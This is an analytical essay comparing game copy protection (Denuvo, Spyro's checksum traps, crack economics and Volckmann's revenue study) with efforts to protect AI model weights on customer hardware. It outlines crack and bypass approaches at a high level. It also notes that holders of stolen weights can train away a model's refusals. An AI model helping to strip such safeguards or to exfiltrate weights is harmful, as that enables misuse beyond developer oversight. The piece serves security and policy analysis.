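# Delaying cracks instead of preventing them: copy protection for games and for AI model weights

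## What copy protection can and cannot do on a customer's own machine

Copy protection, also called digital rights management (DRM), uses technical measures to stop software from running for people without a licence. Computer games used it early. An adventure game of the 1990s might require the player to enter a certain word from the printed manual. Later games would not start without the original disc in the drive, and some publishers then made buyers register online and limited the number of computers per copy. Pirates got past these measures, and protection companies now promise less. Denuvo, the Austrian company behind the best-known protection for PC games, told Kotaku Australia in early 2016 that no product can stop piracy entirely and that its own is meant to protect the first weeks of sales.

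Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a version of the same problem. At least one, Google, sells models that customers can run on their own machines but whose inner workings it keeps secret. A stolen copy of such a model may stay useful, including for causing harm, long after players have lost interest in a pirated game. The same facts about computers apply in both cases, but whether delaying the copy is enough is a harder question for AI models than for games.

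### Why the owner of a computer can copy what runs on it

*Software Protection* (Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues, 2011) describes what researchers call a man-at-the-end attack, in which the attacker is the person who operates the machine. Most computer security instead assumes that the user is trusted and the attacker is somewhere else on the network. A man-at-the-end attacker can read the program, run it step by step and alter it, and can do much the same to the hardware. Falcarin and colleagues therefore expect no released program to remain intact for long, however well its makers protected it.

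A processor can only run instructions in its own language and compute on data it can read. A seller can encrypt the program on the disk, but the machine must have access to the key, and while the program runs, the decrypted instructions and data are somewhere in memory or inside the processor. The owner chooses the operating system, can load tools that record memory while a program runs, and as a last resort can attach instruments to the circuit board. Special chips can make the decrypted material harder for the owner to reach, but they still need it to run the program.

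The standard example is the DVD, which the film industry encrypted with the Content Scrambling System. Every software player had to decrypt the film in order to show it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) explained in *CRYPTO-GRAM, May 15, 2001* that the people who broke the system took the video stream after decryption instead of attacking the encryption. He also argued that copy protection fails even if few people have the skill to break it. A safe that defeats 99.9 per cent of burglars is good because the remaining burglar will probably never come to the house, but copy protection that defeats 99.9 per cent of hackers fails because the remaining hacker can turn his method into a program that anyone can download. Schneier concluded that the industry was doomed to fail. His argument shows that a break will come and will spread, but it doesn't estimate how long the protection will last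 before then, which is all that sellers of delay can offer to extend.

No tool can scramble every program so thoroughly that a customer learns nothing from the code beyond what he could learn by running it. Such a tool, called an obfuscator, would turn a program P into a new program O(P) that computes the same function. Anything a person could efficiently work out from the code of O(P), he could also efficiently work out by feeding inputs to P and reading the outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) proved this impossible in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* by constructing a family of programs that no tool can obfuscate. Anyone who has a working version of one of these programs, however scrambled, can quickly rebuild its source code, while someone who can only query the program learns practically nothing about it.

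The construction is somewhat contrived, as its inventors say, and the proof does not rule out weaker kinds of hiding. Cryptographers have since pursued one of these, indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees only that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, conceded in June 2026 that a secure and usable form is not yet achievable, Unchained reported.

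Barak and his co-authors point out in a footnote to their proof that anyone who has the obfuscated program O(P) can copy it. For piracy, this matters more than the theorem, because even a perfect obfuscator would hide how a program works without stopping anyone from duplicating it. A seller who wants to prevent copying therefore needs a separate mechanism that ties each copy to its buyer, and obfuscation can at best make that mechanism hard to find.

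Commercial protections come with no proof of security. Barak, in a plain-language essay on the result, calls their security "fuzzy" because nobody states exactly what the protection guarantees, and describes a cycle in which somebody builds a protection, an industry uses it, somebody else breaks it, and the builder tries again. There is also no good way to measure a protection's strength in advance, because attackers can reach their goal by many routes. De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* that the field has no universally accepted method for doing so. Sellers have little evidence of how long a new product will last except how long earlier ones did.

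### The licence check and the code that guards it

In everyday speech, "DRM" means all of a game's copy protection, which has two layers. One is the licence check, which establishes whether this copy may run on this machine. For most PC games, it comes with the online shop, such as Valve's Steam or Electronic Arts' Origin. The simplest licence check is a single decision in the program to continue if the licence is valid and stop otherwise. Anyone who finds that decision can rewrite it so that the program always continues. A hacker who uses the name MTW told Kotaku Australia that cracks for games with only Steam's own check tended to appear within minutes of release.

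The other layer is anti-tamper code, which hides and guards the licence check so that it is hard to remove. Irdeto (2020), the company that now owns Denuvo, says its product works on top of the shop's platform and prevents tampering with the licensing system. The shop already requires an internet connection when the customer first starts the game. Denuvo uses that connection to validate the licence again and bind it to the customer's hardware, and needs another only after an update or a significant hardware change. The game can then test whether it is running on the right machine. According to the hackers whom Kotaku Australia consulted, the game's developers place these tests throughout it, and a copy on the wrong machine may start normally and then misbehave in ways that look like ordinary bugs. A cracker who gets the game running therefore cannot be sure that he has found every test.

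Tests of this sort predate Denuvo. Falcarin and colleagues list programs that compute a checksum of their own code and compare it with the expected value, programs that check whether their calculations are correct, and programs that examine the surrounding operating system and hardware for signs of interference.

The layers are less separate than Denuvo claims. Its product issues its own licences for particular hardware, and so performs part of a licence check. Denuvo also has an interest in the distinction, since players have long disliked DRM. The distinction is still useful here because the licence check alone barely delays a crack, and any substantial delay comes from the layer on top.

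### Cracks, bypasses and leaks

A crack is a copy of a program in which someone has removed or disabled the protection. A bypass leaves the program unchanged and feeds its protection false answers from outside. The difference mattered mainly to specialists until the end of 2025, when a group called MKDev published a method that uses a hypervisor, a program that runs underneath the operating system and controls what Windows and everything running in it can detect. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, the player switches off most of the low-level security features of Windows and installs the pirates' hypervisor, which intercepts Denuvo's checks. The protection stays in the game and keeps running, but its checks pass because the answers they receive are false.

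*Resident Evil Requiem*, a big release of early 2026, was both bypassed and cracked. Tom's Hardware reported that a bypass was circulating an hour after the game came out. Outlook Respawn reported that a person known as voices38 cracked it in just over a month. The protection can therefore be said to have lasted either an hour or more than four weeks. Both figures are useful, because a bypass that requires players to turn off their computers' defenses will presumably tempt fewer of them than a clean crack would.

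A leak requires no technical skill. Someone with lawful access, such as an employee, a contractor or a reviewer, passes on a copy. Anti-tamper code is of limited help against such people, and Denuvo sells a separate product for that purpose, TraceMark, which lets a publisher link an unauthorised copy to the person who leaked it, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Denuvo*. TraceMark deters leaks by giving people reason to fear discovery, but a leaked copy still runs.

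Time to crack is the time from a product's release to the first public crack or bypass, and any figure should be labeled as one or the other. When Kotaku Australia gave 78 days for *Just Cause 3* in February 2016, nobody had yet cracked the game, so the number was a minimum. The measure also relies on crackers announcing their successes, so that outsiders can date them. Game crackers compete to be first and do announce them, but a person who steals something in order to misuse it has good reason to keep quiet.

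Time to crack is naturally measured against the sales window, the first weeks after release, when a game earns most of its revenue. This window has no standard length. Kotaku Australia gave Denuvo's goal as at least 60 days without a crack, while an Irdeto data sheet records whether each game was cracked within 15 weeks.

### What the customer holds when the product is an AI model

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which developers adjust step by step during training on enormous quantities of text and other data. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

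Most people use closed models, which run on the developer's computers. Users send requests and get text back, but the weights never leave the developer's buildings. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), this gives the developer a good deal of control after the sale. It can update the safety filters, watch for suspicious use, cut off a customer or shut the whole system down.

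An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone may download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) adds to this definition the other parts a user needs: the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up all later control over it. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which hinders casual users, but nobody can recall the copies people have already made, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses.

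On-premises deployment falls between these arrangements. The developer keeps the model closed but runs it on hardware that the customer holds. Banks, armies and hospitals have reason to want this because their data never leaves the building. In April 2025, Google announced that its Gemini models would become available in this form on Nvidia machines that customers could buy, with or without a connection to outside networks (Shirodkar, 2025). Gemini was the first leading proprietary model offered on premises, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*; OpenAI and Anthropic did not then support this for their latest models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts access to models into seven levels, from fully closed to fully open, but has no level for on-premises deployment.

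Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* specifies that Gemini runs only on hardware configurations that Google has certified, inside confidential virtual machines. The hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and proves to a remote party which software is running. The customer's programs query the model over the local network, and if the protection works, nobody on the premises sees the weights. Still, the machine is in the customer's building, which makes the customer, or anyone who has broken into the customer's systems, a man at the end. If the installation has no outside connection, the developer also cannot monitor what happens there.

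Stolen model weights are easier to use than a stolen copy of a game. The game's files still contain the licence check and the code that guards it, and a pirate can't use them until someone defeats those protections. A weight file is a list of numbers with no check inside it. All its protection is in the surrounding encryption and hardware, so once the numbers are out in readable form there is nothing left to crack. Beyond the weights, RAND says a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture. It estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and on a customer's machine the architecture and the code that runs the model have to be present anyway.

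The safeguards inside the model do not help much either. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a person who holds the weights can train the refusals away, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges this much easier with the weights in hand than through a developer's service. The techniques behind a model are harder to steal than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company can isolate weights as a single digital object, while the techniques are spread over code, documents and what employees know. This makes weights easier to guard, but it also means a thief has only one object to take. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked for good, and cites incidents at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in early 2024.

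### Holding time and the falling value of a copy

If a determined owner can always get at the product in the end, the usefulness of a protection depends on how long it holds and how fast a copy loses value. Suppose that the value of having a copy halves every *h* weeks after release, and that the protection holds for *T* weeks and then fails completely. The protection then covers a share of the total value equal to 1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*). Twelve weeks of protection cover about 94 per cent of the value if it halves every three weeks, but about 15 per cent if it takes a year to halve. These half-lives are invented, but they show how the same protection could succeed in one trade and be nearly useless in another.

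For a game, the relevant value is what customers would still pay for it. A copied model has at least two kinds of value. Its commercial value falls as competitors catch up, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. Its misuse value, which is what the copy is worth to someone who wants to do harm with it, depends on what the model can do and how well potential targets have prepared. This value may not fall at the same speed as the commercial value.

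## The vendors' case for protecting only the first weeks of sales

A pirated copy of a game takes sales from the publisher only while people are still buying the game, and Denuvo's managers based their pitch on that fact. Thomas Goebl, the company's director of sales and marketing, told Futter (2016), in *Game Piracy Isn’t Dead, But It Is On Life Support*, that some group would eventually find a crack or bypass for every game and that the company's goal was "to secure the initial sales window".

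Goebl said in an interview for *Can 'hard to crack' Denuvo win the cat-and-mouse game of PC piracy?* (Parkin, 2016) that his company called its product "hard to crack" and never "uncrackable". He said this even though 3DM, a well-known Chinese cracking group, had failed for over a month to crack *Just Cause 3*, and its founder had predicted that in two years there might be no free games left to play. By October of that year crackers had broken several protected games, and Goebl added in MCV's *Denuvo on fighting the war against piracy* that Denuvo always tells its clients that no protection is unbreakable, to manage their expectations. In August 2018, after another run of quick cracks, sales director Elmar Fischer said in GamesIndustry.biz's *Denuvo* that the company would like its games to stay uncracked forever, but "that just doesn't happen in the games industry".

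The vendors measure success against a low baseline. Before Denuvo, according to Goebl, pirates cracked every PC game with DRM on the day of release, because they had automatic tools for removing the online shops' licences. The publisher Electronic Arts asked for stronger protection and became the first customer with *FIFA 15* in September 2014. A protection that fails after six weeks is still a large improvement over one that fails on the first day.

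The vendors argue that delaying a crack earns money because some pirates will buy a game rather than wait for a free copy. Goebl said he had seen people write on piracy forums that they couldn't wait for the crack and had bought the game. Lucas Catranis of Irdeto conceded to GamesIndustry.biz that some people never intend to pay, but held that others will if the protection is good. The argument applies best to single-player games. Goebl acknowledged in TorrentFreak's *Denuvo Says It’s Still Winning the War Against Games Pirates* that games that need the publisher's servers are harder to pirate anyway.

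Publishers had other reasons to want their games uncracked at launch. Goebl told Parkin that many of Denuvo's clients thought a PC version was more viable if no crack was available on the first day, partly because a pirated PC copy can also take sales from the console version. Doug Bone of the publisher Square Enix pointed out that mass piracy makes it hard to count a game's players, and therefore hard to judge whether a sequel would sell.

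### An earlier case: *Spyro: Year of the Dragon*

Game developers were trying to delay cracks well before Denuvo existed. In 1999, crackers broke *Spyro 2*, a PlayStation game by Insomniac, in little more than a week. The game relied on a standard check for the original disc. For its successor, *Spyro: Year of the Dragon* (2000), the programmer Gavin Dodd added a second check, for changes to the game itself. In *Keeping the Pirates at Bay*, Dodd (2001) assumes that any protection can be cracked and describes how he tried to make cracking slow and tedious.

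The disc check needed exclusive use of the CD drive for about ten seconds, so it could run only once, at start-up. Dodd's additional checks ran in memory and could sit anywhere in the game. Each calculated a number, called a checksum, from a block of data. The number should change if anyone alters the block. A single checksum is easy to defeat. If it is 16 bits long, a cracker can restore the expected value by changing 16 other bits. Dodd therefore ran several over the same data, each with a different starting point and a different step, so that a change that corrected one would make another wrong. He also copied the checking code into many places, because a cracker who disabled a single shared routine would have disabled every check that used it.

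When a check failed, the game kept running. It took away eggs and gems that the player needed to progress, usually in a level other than the one on screen. Sometimes it crashed in odd ways, and the European version switched languages at random. Dodd assumed that crackers play only to the point where the protection they know about would have stopped them, and then release their crack. Several faulty cracks came out. Their users could not tell whether the crack was bad or they had burned the disc badly, and some who had not played far enough to notice the problems insisted that everything worked.

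A working crack took more than two months, and the one for the European version took another month. Dodd was not sure how the crackers had done it, but he suspected that they got past the disc check at start-up and then restored the program to its original state, so that every later checksum came out right. The protection took one programmer three to four weeks, plus some thinking beforehand, or slightly under two per cent of the programming budget. It also added an hour to preparing each test disc and made debugging much harder.

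Dodd estimated that a game makes 30 to 50 per cent of its total sales in its first two months. He took the upper figure from *Spyro 2* and the lower from *Syphon Filter*, which was released outside the holiday season. He had no such figure for *Year of the Dragon* but expected it to follow the pattern. By that estimate, half or more of its sales were still to come when the crack arrived. Dodd called the effect on piracy extremely difficult to measure, but he was sure that the work had been worth it.

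One of Dodd's reasons concerns games in general. Skilled crackers are few and have limited time, so a game that occupies them for weeks delays their work on other games. But difficult protection also attracts them. The group that finally succeeded thanked the programmers for the interesting protection, and Dodd observed that the prestige of being first grows the longer a game goes uncracked.

### Removing the protection, and changing it for the next game

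If protection is only for the launch, publishers should be willing to remove it afterwards, and many do. The publisher of the shooter *Doom* removed Denuvo from the game in December 2016. In Kotaku Australia's *Denuvo Says Doom Dropped Their Anti-Piracy Tech*, Robert Hernandez of Denuvo said that the protection had held for nearly four months and had accomplished its purpose. He denied a rumour that publishers get their money back if a game is cracked too soon. But *Doom* had already been cracked when the publisher removed Denuvo, and a publisher has little reason to keep protection that anyone can get around, whether or not it thinks only the first weeks of sales matter.

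Scheduled removal is better evidence. In a 2021 interview, TorrentFreak's *Denuvo*, the company's chief marketing officer, Steeve Huin, described contracts of 6 or 12 months, which publishers may renew. When the contracts end, he said, the games are re-released without protection. Square Enix has removed Denuvo from games including *Final Fantasy 16* and *Visions of Mana* within six months of release, according to PCGamesN's *Why are PC developers removing Denuvo from their games?* IO Interactive removed it from *007 First Light* two months after the game's 2026 launch, TechSpot reported. Capcom waited a year with *Kunitsu-Gami*, a lesser-known title, and tends to wait longer with its famous series, presumably because demand for them lasts longer, as PC Gamer's *Capcom celebrates the first anniversary of Kunitsu-Gami* suggests.

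Some publishers remove the protection for other reasons, either because it has hurt performance or angered players or because they want to sell through a shop that does not allow DRM. The pattern of removals fits the vendors' account, but it isn't enough by itself to show that protecting the first weeks was worth the money.

Denuvo's chief executive, Reinhard Blaukovitsch, told MCV in 2016 that after each crack the company works out how the crackers did it and updates the product, so the next game gets a changed protection. Goebl described a randomising feature that often makes even an update unnecessary, and Futter reported that new downloadable content for *Dragon Age: Inquisition* set crackers back by weeks because they had to start again. Changing the protection matters to the business as much as the strength of any one version, because a crack costs one publisher the rest of one game's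 sales, but Denuvo can still sell a new delay to the next customer.

Irdeto responded in the same way to the hypervisor bypasses of 2026, promising updated versions for the affected games, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*. In September 2026, Denuvo also sued the cracker voices38 in California over 26 games, apparently its first case against a cracker in the United States, according to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*. Irdeto still advertises a "crack-free window during the initial sales period" in its current AWS Marketplace listing, *Denuvo Anti-Piracy*.

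### What a delay is worth

The vendors have never published a calculation, but their argument translates easily into one. Let *S* be the revenue that a game would earn over its lifetime if nobody cracked it. Suppose that the money comes in at the rate (*S*/*τ*)·e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *t* is the number of weeks since release. The time constant *τ* sets how fast sales fall: after *τ* weeks, they run at about 37 per cent of their starting rate. Adding up everything still to come after week *T* gives *S*·e^(−*T*/*τ*). If a crack in week *T* then displaces a share *d* of those remaining sales, the publisher loses

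*L*(*T*) = *d*·*S*·e^(−*T*/*τ*)

For example, a game might have *S* = $60 million, *d* = 20 per cent and *τ* = 4.3 weeks. The last two values reproduce estimates by the researcher William Volckmann. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that he put the loss at about 20 per cent of revenue for a crack in the first week and 5 per cent for one after six weeks.

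| Time of the crack | Sales still to come | Loss to the publisher | Saved compared with a crack at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | $60 million | $12 million | nothing |
| After 6 weeks | $14.9 million | $3 million | $9 million |
| After 12 weeks | $3.7 million | about $0.75 million | about $11.3 million |

A time constant of 4.3 weeks means that sales halve roughly every three weeks. Under these assumptions, the first week of protection saves about $2.5 million and the twelfth only about $190,000. A year without a crack is therefore worth little more than three months without one, so Goebl and Fischer could give up claiming that protection was permanent without losing much.

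### What a delay costs to buy

Denuvo keeps its prices private, but two sets of terms are public. One comes from a leaked 2020 contract with Crytek, the developer of the *Crysis* games. TechSpot reported a fee of €140,000 per game for the first 12 months and €2,000 for each month after that, plus €60,000 once sales reached 500,000. If the formula is right about the share of revenue that twelve weeks of protection save, a game with lifetime revenue of only about €750,000 would recover the €140,000.

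The other set was a list price on Amazon's marketplace for business software, which PCGamesN gave as $25,000 a month plus $0.50 per activation. Irdeto's listing now prices the service in "usage tokens" at a dollar each and does not specify how many a game needs. If the $60 million game sells at an average of $40, it sells 1.5 million copies. Assuming one activation per copy, three months of protection would cost at most $825,000, against savings of about $11.3 million. The publisher would roughly break even if the true displacement were only 1.5 per cent. Fischer likewise told GamesIndustry.biz that converting even a small percentage of pirates would increase revenue dramatically.

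The monthly fee also gives publishers a reason to remove the protection eventually. If pirates would crack the game as soon as it was removed, another month of protection is worth more than the $25,000 fee until around week 25. Square Enix has been removing protection at about that point, though nobody outside the company knows what it pays or how it decides.

### What has to be true for the case to hold

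These sums depend on sales falling steeply, and Irdeto claims a steeper fall than the example assumes. Irdeto's *Anti-Tamper Technology* (2022) puts up to 59 per cent of a new game's revenue in its first 14 days, compared with 37 per cent under the formula with *τ* = 4.3. Irdeto's *Game Piracy Results in Over $21 Million in Lost Revenue* (2018) gives a figure of up to 80 per cent of sales for eagerly awaited games. Both figures are maximums, and Irdeto sells protection for those two weeks. The console games in Dodd's data sold much more slowly. If sales were spread as they were in that data, two months of protection would prevent only 30 to 50 per cent of the loss, compared with 87 per cent in the example.

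An exponential curve also fails to describe games that keep selling. Capcom shipped just over three million copies of *Resident Evil Village* in the opening week, according to PCGamesN. The total had passed six million after a year and was about eight million when Capcom removed Denuvo, two years after release. With *τ* = 4.3 weeks, second-year sales would have been almost zero, but the game shipped nearly two million copies that year across all platforms. Later copies usually sell at a discount, but a long delay is still worth more for a game like this than the formula implies.

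The vendors have the least evidence on how many pirates would have bought the game. Irdeto's figure of $21 million comes from a big-budget sports game without anti-tamper protection, which pirates cracked on its release day. According to TorrentFreak (2018), the company counted 355,664 downloads through torrents (a file-sharing method) in two weeks and multiplied them by the retail price. Irdeto called the result a "potential" loss, which is fair only if every downloader might have paid full price. If one in ten would have, the loss was about $2 million. Fischer admitted that it is very hard to tell how many would have bought the game. Neither he nor Catranis could give figures for Denuvo's success, and Goebl had offered only the forum posts.

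A pirate who decides on launch day whether to buy or wait does not know when the crack will come, and can only guess from how long other games have lasted. More people should therefore buy the next protected game after a run of long delays than after a run of quick cracks, even if that game then goes uncracked for months. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats each game separately. It also leaves out any customers who decide not to buy because of the protection itself.

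Finally, the formula assumes that the loss begins on the day a crack becomes public, but some early cracks only partly work. The first one for *Dragon Age: Inquisition* took five weeks and worked only with Windows 7 and certain Intel processors, and pirates waited ten months for a version that ran on all systems. An early crack of *Mad Max* kicked players out of the game when they opened the minimap. Such cracks probably displace fewer sales than a fully working one would, so the loss may build up in stages. Before any crack is public, the publisher has almost nothing to fear from people able to make one, because if a cracker succeeded in the first week and kept the result to himself, the publisher would lose only one sale.

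## The critics' case, and what the revenue evidence shows

Critics of copy protection object that it places burdens on paying customers that vendors don't count, and that people who download a crack avoid. They also argue that most pirates would never have bought the game, so a delay saves few sales. And the publisher has to pay for the delay before anyone knows how long it will last. The burdens on customers and the expense to publishers are easy to document. Resolving the dispute over lost sales requires data, and there was very little for games until William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, published a study in 2024.

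### What paying customers put up with

Anti-tamper code uses processor time, and players have long suspected that it slows games down. Some developers have agreed. In 2018, Katsuhiro Harada, the director of *Tekken 7*, blamed Denuvo for frame rate drops in the PC version. Companies typically dismiss such complaints, according to Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*. ISFE, the European games industry's trade body, described the industry's protections as "minimally invasive" in its *Ecorys Analysis on the Impact of Copyright Infringement* (2018).

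Steeve Huin of Denuvo gave a more specific answer to Ars Technica in 2023. He said that players almost never get to compare the same version of a game with and without protection. The unprotected version usually comes months later, after the developer has made other fixes, so a difference in speed may not come from Denuvo. This is a sound objection to most of the comparisons that players publish. But only the publisher and Denuvo have matching versions, so customers cannot settle the question themselves. Huin in effect conceded this when he said that the company planned to give such pairs to independent reviewers.

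Licence checks can also inconvenience buyers. When Electronic Arts released *Spore* in 2008, it let each buyer activate the game three times, after which they had to ask the company for more activations. Denuvo's online checks failed in November 2021, when an expired web domain left buyers of several games unable to start them for some hours, while pirates with cracked copies were unaffected.

If Denuvo's servers ever closed for good, a game that still had the protection would not start on a new computer. Games that depend on their publisher's servers can stop working altogether. When Ubisoft shut down the servers of its racing game *The Crew* in March 2024, people who had paid for it could no longer play it, even alone. Anti-tamper code did not cause that, but critics object to both kinds of dependence because the buyer's copy works only as long as some company keeps a server running. A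 publisher can largely answer this objection to Denuvo by removing it a few months after launch.

Buyers do not always know what they are paying for, either. IO Interactive added Denuvo to *007 First Light* only days before release, after it had begun taking pre-orders, according to TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026).

Any of this could reduce a publisher's sales. The Rotterdam School of Management's *Studie* reports research at the school suggesting that games with Denuvo get worse ratings than games without it. A low rating may put off buyers who have no opinion about DRM. But publishers choose which games to protect, and those games may get worse ratings for other reasons, such as a high price.

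### Selling without protection

*Guideline for the Production of Digital Rights Management (DRM)* (2023) describes GOG, an online shop that sells every game without DRM, including games that have it in other shops. Customers can store the installer and use it again years later without asking anyone. The Polish game developer CD Projekt set up GOG and owned it until the end of December 2025. CD Projekt also sells its own games without DRM, including *Cyberpunk 2077*, which came out in December 2020 and sold about 13 million copies on PC and consoles in its first ten days or so.

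*Cyberpunk 2077* shows that a game can sell extremely well without protection, but nobody knows what it would have earned with protection. CD Projekt also had a famous name and years of goodwill from players who dislike DRM, advantages a new developer can't copy. GOG can't offer a game at launch if the publisher insists on protecting it then, so it depends on publishers who don't fear piracy much or no longer fear it for that game.

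Moshirnia (2016), in *Giant Pink Scorpions*, considered two further alternatives: letting buyers pay what they want, and building protection into the game without entirely shutting pirates out. Gavin Dodd did the latter when he let pirated copies of *Spyro* run but took away the player's gems. Pay-what-you-want pricing makes sense if most pirates find games too expensive, but it gives up revenue if many of them would have paid full price.

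### How many pirates would have bought the game

The industry has often described piracy as enormous. In a law article, Darroch cited research suggesting that 90 per cent of PC games in circulation in Europe were pirate copies, and an estimate that piracy cost the British industry £1.45 billion in console sales in 2010.

A 90 per cent piracy rate need not mean that the industry is losing most of its customers. *another view on piracy not mine*, a post on GOG's forum, gives an example in which one gamer in five is a pirate who downloads 125 games a year, while each of the others buys three or four. Pirates then hold about 90 per cent of all copies. If every pirate would otherwise have bought as many games as the average customer, the industry would be losing 20 per cent of its potential revenue. The loss would be smaller if some pirates would have bought fewer games or none.

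Even the 90 per cent figure may be too high. Anders Drachen of Aalborg University tracked game downloads over the file-sharing system BitTorrent for three months in 2010 and 2011 and counted about 12.6 million different users. According to PC Gamer, he concluded that earlier reports had exaggerated the scale of piracy. Publishers have also struggled to estimate their losses. Christian Svensson, then an executive at Capcom, said his company had tried to do so but had to make "cascading assumptions" that it could not check, according to CinemaBlend's *Publishers Think 90% Of PC Gamers Are Pirates*.

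To measure how a crack affects a game's sales, a researcher needs to know what the same game would have sold if nobody had cracked it, and a more accurate count of pirates would not provide that figure.

### Volckmann's comparison of early and late cracks

Volckmann's *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published online in *Entertainment Computing* in 2024, covers 86 games released on Steam with Denuvo between September 2014 and the end of 2022. He compared these games with each other, according to whether and when someone had cracked them. Comparing them with unprotected games would have been of little use, because publishers tend to buy protection for the games they expect to sell well.

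This comparison works only if crackers do not tend to reach the best-selling or worst-selling games first. Volckmann therefore looked for features that might explain how soon a game was cracked. According to heise online's *Games*, he found none, and neither more expensive games nor games with better user ratings were cracked sooner. He could then "exploit the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked", as TweakTown quotes him. If chance decides which games have been cracked by, say, their fourth week, the revenue of the uncracked games indicates what the others would have earned without a crack.

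Steam does not publish sales, so Volckmann used the numbers of user reviews and people playing as stand-ins, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. He estimated that a crack in the first week reduces total revenue by about 20 per cent and one after six weeks by 5 per cent, the figures used in the earlier example. He put the loss from a crack after twelve weeks at almost nothing, WN Hub reported. He saw little justification for keeping Denuvo longer than three months. He said publishers could then remove it "with minimal losses" and might gain some customers who strongly dislike DRM.

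These estimates support the vendors' main claim and give an independent researcher's figure for displacement, which Denuvo's managers could never supply. They also support the critics on long contracts. On this evidence, keeping Denuvo in a game after two years earns the publisher almost nothing, while customers still have to put up with it.

The 20 per cent loss applies only to the earliest cracks, and most cracks come later, though newspapers and websites reported it as the cost of piracy in general. According to Mein-MMO's *20 Percent*, three quarters of the protections in the study lasted about seven weeks, half lasted five months, and a quarter lasted more than a year. If cracks arrive evenly between those dates and the loss follows the curve from the vendors' case, a publisher that buys Denuvo should expect to lose about 3 per cent of revenue to cracks, compared with 20 per cent if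 pirates had the game from the first day. For the $60 million game in the earlier example, protection would save about $10 million before fees.

This weakens the critics' argument about unpredictability. Nothing about a game predicts when its protection will fail, so buying protection is a gamble, but by the record up to 2022 it was a good one. A large publisher with ten games a year can expect its good and bad luck to even out. A small studio with a single game has about a one in four chance of a crack within seven weeks, which would cost it between 4 and 20 per cent of its revenue, with no other game to make up the loss. The calculation also depends on new protections lasting as long as the old ones did.

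### Weak points in the estimate

Volckmann can use Steam reviews to measure relative changes in sales without knowing what share of buyers write them, as long as that share stays the same. If one buyer in fifty always writes a review, a 20 per cent fall in sales causes a 20 per cent fall in reviews. Only owners of a game can review it on Steam, so pirates do not inflate the count. But people who buy a game at launch are probably keener on it than people who buy it at a discount a year later, and more likely to review it. Reviews would then make sales appear to fall faster than they do, and a crack after twelve weeks would seem less harmful than it is. Counts of current players fall slowly when new sales drop, because they include people who bought the game weeks ago.

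Steam is also only part of the market. If a crack on PC keeps some people from buying the console version, as Denuvo's clients feared, the loss does not appear in Steam's numbers.

The small number of early cracks is a more serious problem. If three quarters of the protections lasted seven weeks, crackers broke only 21 or 22 of the 86 games before that, and only some of those in the first week or two. The 20 per cent figure comes from the part of the curve with the fewest games, where one or two unusual releases could change it considerably. Press accounts of the study also differ. heise online gives an average loss of 15 per cent and a median of 20 per cent for the first twelve weeks, which suggests that a few games lost far less than the rest. Mein-MMO describes the loss as minimal after 28 days, which is hard to reconcile with 5 per cent after six weeks. The evidence for a decline over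 three months is stronger than the evidence for any single figure within that period.

Volckmann found no pattern in 86 games, but one could still exist, because price and user ratings are poor measures of how eagerly people awaited a game. If crackers went first for the most anticipated games, and sales of those games also drop most steeply after launch, then some of the drop that Volckmann attributes to piracy would have happened anyway. Drachen found that games with better reviews attracted more downloads. Both findings can be true, since pirates may prefer good games while crackers target whichever protection they can break first, but Drachen's result means that the damage from an equally early crack may vary a lot from game to game.

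It is also unclear why late cracks do so little harm. heise online attributes this to PC games earning very little after twelve weeks, but *Resident Evil Village* went on selling millions of copies for two years. Another possibility is that people who wait for a lower price are less likely to be pirates, since an impatient pirate has either bought the game or lost interest by then. Volckmann's result could then hold even for games that sell for years, because the share of sales displaced by piracy would shrink along with sales. The earlier formula holds that share constant while sales fall, so fitting it to his numbers would overstate how quickly sales decline.

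The study's largest gap is that it covered only games with Denuvo. Customers who refuse to buy such games were missing from the sales of both cracked and uncracked games, so comparing the two cannot measure how many sales Denuvo drives away. If Volckmann's estimate is right, and an unprotected game would lose the full 20 per cent, Denuvo would have to drive away more than one paying customer in six to leave the publisher worse off, ignoring its fee. That seems unlikely for a big release, given how many people buy such games. But for a small game whose audience cares about DRM, or one that few people would bother to pirate, Denuvo could easily lose more sales than it saves.

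### The European survey that found no loss

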